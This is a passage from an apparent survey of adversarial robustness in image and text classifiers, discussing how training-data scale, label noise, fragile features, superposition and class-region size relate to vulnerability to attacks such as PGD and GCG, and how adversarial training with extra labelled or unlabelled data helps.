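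In another experiment in the same study, widening the networks shrank their gradients and made them more resistant to FGSM and PGD, but they remained fragile under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The researchers concluded that extra width gave no real robustness. Extra data did eventually help against the Carlini-Wagner attack, so vanishing gradients may not explain the whole rise in measured robustness, but that rise isn't reliable evidence without a test by AutoAttack or something similar.

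### Thirty-six models and up to 22 billion images

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after a change. They averaged it over six kinds of change:

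- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture
- manipulations with objects from another image collection
- standard corruptions such as noise, blur and frost
- paintings and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object

A straight line through the 36 results gives

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of images),

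in percentage points. Ten times as much data therefore goes with a success rate 3.16 points lower. Over the whole range, the line falls from about 36% to 23%.

Models with more training data also tend to have more parameters, however (the correlation is 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they got

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(number of images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

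Training on ten times as much data lowers the attack success rate by only 0.46 points, while using ten times as many parameters lowers it by 12.53. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the rate by just 2 points if the model stayed the same size.

The figure of 0.46 is uncertain because it is based on 36 models and two correlated quantities. CLIP models (which learn to match images with captions) of the same design were almost always more robust when trained on a larger dataset, which suggests that the amount of data matters. Other results point to data quality and model size. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against the largest version of DINOv2, which learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected images. The best SigLIP models nearly matched it, but they had about 155 times as much data. All four sizes of DINOv2 learned from the same images,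 and the larger ones were more robust.

Unlike the attacks in most research on adversarial examples, these have no budget ε, don't use the model's gradients, and in many cases resemble accidents more than an opponent's search for the worst possible change. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work, but other researchers have tried them on some of the same models and got very different results.

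### The same models under gradient attacks

*Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that a small DINOv2 model handles blur, JPEG compression and colour removal well, but its performance collapses on every measure under a plain PGD attack. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) also finds DINOv2 "extremely vulnerable" to PGD, even when the attacker disrupts the model's internal features without knowing what task they will be used for. The DINOv2 family, which led the ranking for robustness to visible changes, therefore has little protection against small adversarial changes.

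CLIP is also highly vulnerable to white-box attacks, according to *ATAC* (2025), although its original version was trained on 400 million captioned images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports that CLIP's robust accuracy against attacks with small perturbation budgets averages less than 4% over 15 datasets, and that ordinary fine-tuning on clean images raises this only to about 6%. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe such models as susceptible and use adversarial training as the remedy. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) finds that PGD attacks fool both LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about images, and that their robustness doesn't follow their standard accuracy.

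These results show that web-scale data isn't enough, but not whether it helps at all. Testing that requires training the same design on datasets of different sizes. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, tested vision transformers (ViT) and convolutional residual networks (ResNet) that were first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. All the models then had the same final training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attack used eight steps of PGD and could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, a single brightness step. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images.

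| Network | Parameters | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 86 million | 17.2% | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 million | 16.0% | 24.7% | 17.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 million | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 million | 4.8% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
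| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 7.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.9% |
| Average | | 10.6% | 14.9% | 13.9% |

Average robustness rises by only 3.3 points with 230 times as much data, and all of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that larger datasets improve robustness, which is true of the average but not of every network. The residual networks gained between 6 and 12 points, while the two smaller transformers lost 8 or 9. These differences are too large to be sampling error, which is about one point for each figure. Even the most robust network's accuracy falls from 81.9% on unaltered images to 24.7% on adversarial ones.

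The measured benefit of extra data depends heavily on the attack. Under FGSM, the average for the same networks rises from 26.2% to 38.1%, so the benefit appears more than three times as large as under the stronger attack. Testing on natural corruptions instead can reverse the result. As its training data grew, ViT-B/16's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 67.7% on corrupted images but fell from 14.3% to 5.4% under PGD.

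Other white-box tests are similarly mixed. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) used PGD and AutoAttack on models that included convolutional networks trained on 100 million and 940 million images. They found no significant improvement from ordinary pre-training on larger datasets. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports that pre-training on ImageNet-21K (about 14 million images) made two families of network more robust and a third, the Swin transformers, less robust. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) found that ordinary pre-training on 14 million images before adversarial training was no better than pre-training on 1.2 million. One possible reason is that the extra images contain the same non-robust features, and ordinary training still rewards a network for using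 them.

### What else changes with the size of a dataset

Larger datasets often differ from smaller ones in other ways that affect robustness. ImageNet-21K, for example, has about 21,000 classes, compared with 1,000 in the usual version of ImageNet. When Sun and colleagues trained networks on increasing numbers of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN, the networks generally became easier to fool. The extra classes in a larger dataset could therefore hide a benefit from its extra images.

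The training objective changes too, because billions of images are too many to label by hand, so the largest collections tend to use captions or no labels. In the comparison of 36 models, the average attack success rate was 34.3% for supervised models, 27.9% for models trained to match images with captions, and 28.4% for models trained without labels. These groups also differ in size and data, and Zimmerli and colleagues think the objective itself matters little. It seems to matter more under AutoAttack, at least for transformers. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* reports a gain from MAE, which trains the network to fill in missing parts of images.

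Xiong and colleagues found that most papers in their survey examine one property of the data at a time, although changing one usually changes others. For example, enlarging a dataset may make its classes denser, which is associated with higher robustness, but it may also add more mislabeled examples.

### Wrong labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that memorising wrong labels can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples even if its standard accuracy is excellent. Suppose a network memorises a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". An attacker who can move another dog picture close enough to the mislabelled photograph can make the network classify that picture as a cat. Adding data with the same share of wrong labels creates more places where this attack can work.

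Their theorem covers any classifier that fits its training set without error. A simple case has k equally likely clusters of inputs, each belonging to one class and small enough for the attacker to move any input to any other in the same cluster. Each training label is wrong with probability η. A cluster becomes vulnerable as soon as it contains one wrong label, so the average share of vulnerable inputs after n examples is

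1 − (1 − η/k)ⁿ.

With 1,000 clusters and 1% wrong labels, this share is 9.5% after 10,000 examples, 63% after 100,000 and 99.995% after a million. According to the theorem,

n ≥ (k/η) × log(k/δ)

examples are enough to make every cluster vulnerable with probability at least 1 − δ. In this case, about 990,000 examples give a probability of 95%. The standard error can stay at practically zero throughout, because the classifier only has to be wrong at the mislabelled points themselves.

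The extra data does harm only because the classifier memorises it, though. After 100,000 examples, a typical cluster has about 100 labels, one of them wrong. A classifier that took a majority vote within each cluster would be robust, and more data would make it more reliable.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset. They made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was slight, the mislabelled images were too similar to the others for the network to memorise them, so it stayed robust. With strong pixel noise, it memorised them all, and at some rates of label noise its error under PGD attack jumped while its test error stayed close to zero. Most adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. There were far fewer adversarial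 examples early in training, when the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones.

Real datasets also contain wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found several in MNIST and CIFAR-10, which ordinary training fitted and adversarial training did not. They also gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, about 9,000 images. A network trained in the ordinary way fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 examples, all but three of them from the randomised part. Adversarial training therefore still fitted most of the random labels.

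It is less clear how much of the weakness of real classifiers comes from label noise. Photographs rarely lie within a few brightness steps of each other, so covering them could take an enormous number of small clusters, and the theorem would then require an enormous number of examples. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem but also finds that human labelling mistakes do less harm than random ones at the same rate. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows in theory that fitting noisy data can make the error under attack extremely large even when the true function is robust. But Sanyal and colleagues say that removing wrong labels isn't enough, and that classifiers are more vulnerable in practice than memorised noise can explain.

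More informative labels can lower a network's error under attack without adding images. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrow classes that form broader groups. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the narrow classes and added up its scores within each group, and trained another directly on the broad groups. The first had a lower error under attack at every perturbation size they tried. This is consistent with the finding that more classes make a network easier to fool, because both networks here had to get only the broad group right.

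### Language models as text classifiers

Model size and the amount of data are easier to separate for text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used Pythia, a family of language models of many sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens (words or pieces of words). They turned each model into a classifier by training it on 20,000 examples of a task, such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review is positive. The attacker could add a short string to the end of a text. The strongest attack, GCG, starts with ten arbitrary tokens. In each round, it uses gradients to find promising replacements and keeps the best one.

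Larger models were often more robust, but not always. On film reviews, GCG succeeded against the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, almost every time, and against the largest, with about 12 billion, less than 20% of the time. On spam, the attack was more successful against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 family was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many as the first family. Its larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam. The two families differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the extra text, but even with that text, larger models were not reliably more robust.

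Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, then trained it on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, or 1,000 attacked texts. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation.

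This protection depended on where the attacker put the string. When the attacker moved it from the end of a spam message to a point 90% of the way through, the large models kept most of their resistance, but the small models kept much less. When the attacker put it at the beginning, no model resisted reliably.

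## Explanations of why classifiers are vulnerable

Classifiers trained in the ordinary way on hundreds of millions of images are still easy to fool, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to be the whole cause. Researchers have looked for other causes in the data, in the way networks store what they learn, in the shape of the region that a network assigns to each class, and in the random weights that training starts from. These explanations imply different effects from adding more data.

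### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers are vulnerable because they learn non-robust features, which are patterns in photographs that help predict the label but are fragile and invisible to people. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns as readily as visible features such as ears or a tail.

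In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it averages zero. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its sign tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst permitted change:

average of ( minimum of y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ ) > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

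Suppose an input consists of two independent numbers. The first averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second number separates the classes better, because its averages lie five standard deviations from zero. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 250. A typical input of the first class then scores 1 + 25 = 26, but lowering its second number by 0.2 changes the score to −24. More training data would only make the estimate of the second weight more precise. A classifier that used only the first number would have a robust error of 21% against an attacker who can change each number by up to 0.2, but its standard error would be 16% instead of almost zero.

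Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they chose a target class, ran 100 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make the network assign the image to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a second network from scratch on these images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

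One version of the experiment used target classes picked at random. The other always used the next class in a fixed order, so every dog might be labeled "frog". The experiment also covered a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
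| Altered, next class in order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. In the last version, a network that learned from what people can see would do even worse, because it would, for example, call every dog a frog.

A shortage of examples can't explain these results. If the attack exploited only stray weights, as in the invented example with 10,000 noise coordinates, a second classifier trained on the relabelled inputs would do no better than guessing on new inputs. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar point about the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. At least part of a real adversarial perturbation must therefore be patterns that also occur in images neither network has seen.

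If different networks learn the same patterns, that would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images, using the next class as each image's label. The designs that did best on the real test set were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the first network.

The same researchers built another dataset to test whether removing fragile patterns makes ordinary training safe. For each training image, they recorded the activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then chose a different image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label, so only the patterns that the robust network uses should help predict that label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary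 network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Later tests weakened this second result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that networks trained on the "robust" images have little robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured a robust accuracy of 42.2% at ε = 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network at 8/255. They attribute this to fragile patterns that remain in the images, because a robust feature can be a combination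 of many non-robust ones, which a newly trained network can use separately.

Li and colleagues also question how real the patterns are. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using supervised training and three methods that need no labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned representations. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust features kept only 31% of the accuracy obtained from full images under the least favourable method, while the robust ones kept 79%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This makes the features less like general knowledge about images, but the explanation requires only that they predict labels under supervised training, and they do.

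Some adversarial examples don't use such patterns, which is a bigger gap in the explanation. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't change the answers of similar networks. Crawford and colleagues relabelled images with this kind of perturbation and trained new networks on them. Accuracy on the real test set was 11.3% and 7.8%, or roughly chance. With ordinary perturbations, the same procedure gave 62.0% and 33.4%, close to the original results.

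One study uses the term "adversarial bugs" for quirks of a single network that an attack can exploit. It attacked one CIFAR-10 network and measured how far the attack moved the average prediction of four others, trained on the same images from different random starts. A score of 1 means the prediction moved as far as it typically differs between unaltered images of the two classes involved. The share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 was 64.3% at a perturbation budget (ε) of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small perturbations therefore often exploit quirks, but at the customary budget of 8/255 almost all successful attacks use patterns that the networks share.

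The two weaknesses respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average perturbation needed to disturb the shared patterns stayed at about 3/255 with this method but rose to about 13/255 with adversarial training.

If fragile patterns are the main cause of the vulnerability, a network given more data under ordinary training should learn to use them better and remain just as easy to fool. A network trained adversarially must instead learn to ignore these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this leaves less usable information in each image, so a robust network should need more images, as Schmidt and colleagues found.

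### More features than dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. A layer with m neurons outputs m numbers, so it can keep at most m features completely separate. Networks seem to store many more by giving each feature its own direction in the m-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂, … and directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1, the layer's output h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j gives

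vⱼ · h = aⱼ + (sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i).

The sum in brackets is interference, which usually stays small because few features are active in any one input. Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. If three of these are fully active, the interference is at most 0.3. But an attacker who changes all 100 by 0.1, each in the harmful direction, adds 1, which is as much as feature j contributes at full strength. The arithmetic is the same as for an attack on a linear score.

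Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, the storing of more features than a network has units, makes networks vulnerable. They used toy networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features per unit when each feature is active less often, so the researchers varied superposition across 30 networks by varying how often features were active, from 10% to 100% of the time. They attacked each network with a change to the input one tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, except for a dip where the network arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making features active less often also changes the inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this by itself should make attacks harder.

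They then reversed the experiment by training toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per unit than ordinary ones trained on equally rare features. In one pair the researchers examined closely, features in the adversarially trained network overlapped about half as much on average as those in the ordinary one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

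The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in one. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, using either ordinary training or adversarial training with increasing budgets. For each network, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training may instead have discarded fragile patterns and left fewer features to store, which would also make the reconstructions more accurate. In another test, a PGD attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, which is consistent with the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features.

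Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, provide the main evidence against the idea that adversarial training works by reducing superposition. They also use a sparse autoencoder, but they calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity and from it the effective number of features,

F = exp( −sum of pᵢ log pᵢ ).

If 50 features are equally active and the rest are silent, F is 50. Dividing F by the number of neurons measures superposition. In simple tasks with plenty of neurons, adversarial training increased superposition while making the network more robust. In harder tasks or smaller networks, it reduced superposition. A network can therefore become more robust while storing more features, perhaps because their new arrangement does less harm.

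Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the clearest demonstration that superposition can cause adversarial examples. Each of their artificial inputs contains evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The researchers can therefore recalculate the correct label after an attack and count only genuine mistakes. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers with a matrix W and compares the result with a stored direction for each class. The most efficient attack from class s to class t is proportional to

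Wᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where w_s and w_t are the two stored directions. The perturbations that PGD found matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When m equalled k, the network had room to keep all classes separate, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget. Widening the network was enough to eliminate adversarial examples, without any change in the amount of data.

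Whether attacks transferred between these networks depended on how the features occurred together. When the features occurred independently, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the inputs made every network arrange the features in nearly the same way, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. If attacks exploit overlaps between the directions that represent classes in this layer, pushing an image of a truck towards "car" should also change the other classes' scores predictably. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap in this layer can't be the main reason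 there, although features could interfere in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition, in which features have overlapping directions, is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

These experiments varied the width of the network, the inputs and the training method, but not the number of examples, so the effect of more data has to be inferred. More data doesn't give a network more dimensions, but it may give the network more features worth storing, which would increase interference. A wide network should be less affected than a narrow one. The vision transformers that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since more data made only the larger ones more robust, but eight networks of varied design are too few to confirm it.

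### Class regions that are too large

The next explanation starts from all the images that a network would assign to a class, including those that no one would ever photograph. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample from it by starting with random noise and following the gradient that raises the probability of the class until the confidence passes 90%.

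They measure the dimension of such a set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their D principal directions:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If the samples spread equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, this equals 20. The other method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. In d dimensions, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ. On a line, half the samples have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first, but in 20 dimensions only about one in a million do. Fitting d to the observed ratios estimates the dimension. With too few samples the estimate is too low, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their large estimates as lower bounds.

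For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of a class region is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gives a dimension of at least 500. For natural images of one class, the two methods give about 10 and 20. The same contrast appears with larger images and with CLIP.

| Network | Numbers per image | Participation ratio, network's region | Participation ratio, natural images |
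|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A simplified model relates dimension to vulnerability. Suppose that the class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with typical radius R, centred at a random point in the D-dimensional cube of all possible images. Two random points in the cube differ in each coordinate by an amount whose average square is 1/6. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid doesn't extend into, the whole difference remains. In the other d directions, the two points are about √(d/6) apart, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance. The average squared distance from a random image to the region is therefore about

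(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where the second term becomes zero if R is larger than √(d/6). In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension.

The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, since an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move an image a squared distance of only about 3. The formula also shows that a high-dimensional set isn't necessarily close to a random image unless it is also large. A ball of radius 1 extends in all 3,072 directions, but its average squared distance from a random image is about 468.

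If large regions cause vulnerability, more robust networks should have regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this for 18 CIFAR-10 networks with widely varying robust accuracies. The most robust ones had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of natural images. Their class regions also lay farther from random noise than those of less robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples for deer, dogs and horses were recognisable. These were among its classes with the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140. Samples from less robust networks mostly looked like noise.

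The correlation is partly built into the measurement. Random noise has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072. If a tiny change makes a network classify noise as a cat, the sample is still almost pure noise, and the participation ratio stays close to that maximum. A high dimension may therefore be another sign that small changes are enough to fool the network, rather than the reason they are. The comparison with natural images is also uneven. People still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, so the set of images they would accept as cats extends at least a little in every direction. A stronger test would shrink a network's class regions without training it on attacks and then measure its robust accuracy.

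The CLIP results are the most relevant to the amount of training data. Salvatore and colleagues defined CLIP's region for a caption as all images with a similarity to it of at least 0.6. Photographs that fit a simple caption typically reach about 0.3 and noise about 0.25, so the region leaves out ordinary photographs. Yet despite CLIP's huge training set, the region fills about 90% of the available dimensions, and it is just as large for a caption of random letters.

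If natural images of a class vary in only about 20 dimensions, a larger training set covers those dimensions more densely but doesn't train the network on variation in the thousands of others. More examples would help only if they included correctly labeled images from outside the usual range, such as the adversarially altered images used in adversarial training.

### Networks that have learned nothing

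Some networks have adversarial examples before they have seen any data. The simplest case is a linear score w · x with d random weights. Its typical size is ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, because the random terms mostly cancel. An attacker can reverse its sign by moving x a distance of about ‖x‖/√d parallel to w. For an image with 3,072 numbers, that distance is about 1.8% of ‖x‖.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) summarises the proofs for deep networks that followed. The first covered random fully connected networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before. Later papers relaxed and then dropped the restriction on width, and one showed that a single gradient step finds an adversarial example. Daniely extends the result to convolutional networks with a simpler proof, but this proof doesn't show how to find the perturbation.

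In the proof, random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new weights. The proof can therefore keep the network fixed and rotate the input at random. If the network's activation functions are odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), the network gives opposite answers to x and −x, so each answer covers half of all rotations. In high dimensions, any set containing half of the rotations comes close to almost all the others (a case of concentration of measure). Almost every input is therefore close to one that gets the opposite answer.

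For a fully connected network with d inputs, the theorem guarantees an adversarial example within a distance of

τ‖x‖/√(d − 2)

with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32). Taking τ = 12 makes the probability 98%. With 3,072 inputs, however, the distance is then 22% of the image's length, which is too large to explain changes that people can't see. The convolutional version has a more serious limitation for photographs. In that version, d is the number of channels at each position, and a colour photograph has only three. Daniely proves a similar theorem for the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, in networks with a fixed number of layers. It also requires many channels.

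These proofs show that adversarial examples can exist without any training data, so a shortage of data isn't necessary for them. But an untrained network is no better than guessing, and training might remove the weakness. One reason to think ordinary training removes it only in part is that the gradient that updates a neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network is a weighted sum of training inputs. If no training input has a component in a given direction, the neuron keeps its random starting weight in that direction, unless something like weight decay shrinks it. Natural images vary very little in most directions, and a larger collection varies in mostly the same directions as a smaller one.

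Goodfellow and colleagues added noise to the training images, which made them vary in all directions, but the network was still about as easy to fool. This suggests that leftover random weights aren't the main cause of the vulnerability.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes could operate in the same network, but fragile patterns and superposition can each cause adversarial examples without the other. In the example with two numbers, the best classifier is vulnerable although it has only two features and doesn't need superposition. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the patterns aren't fragile, because changing the evidence enough to alter a sound judgement also changes the correct label, yet a narrow network is still vulnerable. Either cause could also make class regions too large, since a network that reacts to thousands of faint patterns will accept many strange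 images.

Researchers disagree about which cause matters most for photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain why networks learn from seemingly mislabelled images, because the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features. A direct test would be to make those images with a network that has no superposition. If a second network could still learn from them, fragile patterns in the data would be enough to explain the result. However, nobody knows how to build a network without superposition for real images.

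Separating these causes from a shortage of examples is easier, and Crawford and colleagues' method could do it with one change. Their four comparison networks learned from the same images as the network under attack, so a chance pattern in those images could mislead all five and pass for a real feature. The change would be to add comparison networks trained on separate images. If an attack also affected these networks, it would be using patterns common to all such data. If it affected only networks trained on the same images, it would be using accidents of the sample, as one would expect from a shortage of examples. If it affected no other network, it would probably depend on the random start.

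Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with two halves of MNIST suggests that chance features of the training sample contribute to vulnerability, because adversarial examples transferred more often between networks trained on the same images. Repeating the expanded test with progressively larger training sets would show how quickly this contribution shrinks and how much vulnerability remains without it.

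## Adversarial training with more real and synthetic data

Ordinary training on a larger dataset makes some networks harder to fool and others easier to fool. Extra images help adversarial training much more reliably, and they account for most of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2019. This is partly because adversarial training on a fixed set of images goes wrong in a way that ordinary training rarely does.

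### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 and tracked robust accuracy after each epoch, or pass through the training set. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the network's parameters, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% under PGD shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images was still decreasing. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, test results usually keep improving slightly as training continues, even after the network fits every training image.

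They found the same decline on other datasets. The table gives robust accuracy on test images under an ℓ∞ attack.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

(The best figures are slightly too high, because the researchers used the test images themselves to find the peak.)

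The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network saved when its robust accuracy was near its peak. It also changes how earlier results compare. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images. Plain PGD training with early stopping did as well as TRADES, whose reported robust accuracy of 56.6% had seemed a substantial advance. The TRADES figure came from a network saved before the end of training, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%.

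They tried many other remedies, including penalties on large weights, training images with a patch masked out, and blends of two images. Only adding unlabelled images did better than early stopping alone. With those images, accuracy varied wildly from one epoch to the next, but at its best it was higher than early stopping could achieve on the original images. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted.

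It makes sense that extra images would help. Over 200 epochs, a network sees each CIFAR-10 training image 200 times. The attack is new each time, but it changes no pixel by more than 8/255, so the picture stays essentially the same. Late in training, the network can therefore lower its loss by learning to resist attacks on these particular pictures, and what it learns doesn't carry over to other pictures. It can't do this with pictures it seldom sees again.

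### Extra images without labels

Robustness may not require many labelled images, which are expensive to produce. A robust classifier has to give the same answer everywhere near an input, and training can encourage this without using the correct label, as the penalty in TRADES does.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, built a method on this idea, which they call robust self-training. It has three steps:

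1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Use it to guess a label for every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on both sets, treating the guesses as if they were correct.

The first classifier has no robustness, but it doesn't need any, because nobody has attacked the images it labels.

Carmon and colleagues prove that this works in the Gaussian model, the two overlapping clouds for which Schmidt and colleagues showed that robustness needs many more examples. The final classifier averages the unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label. If c is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, this average is

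w = cθ + (average of the noise).

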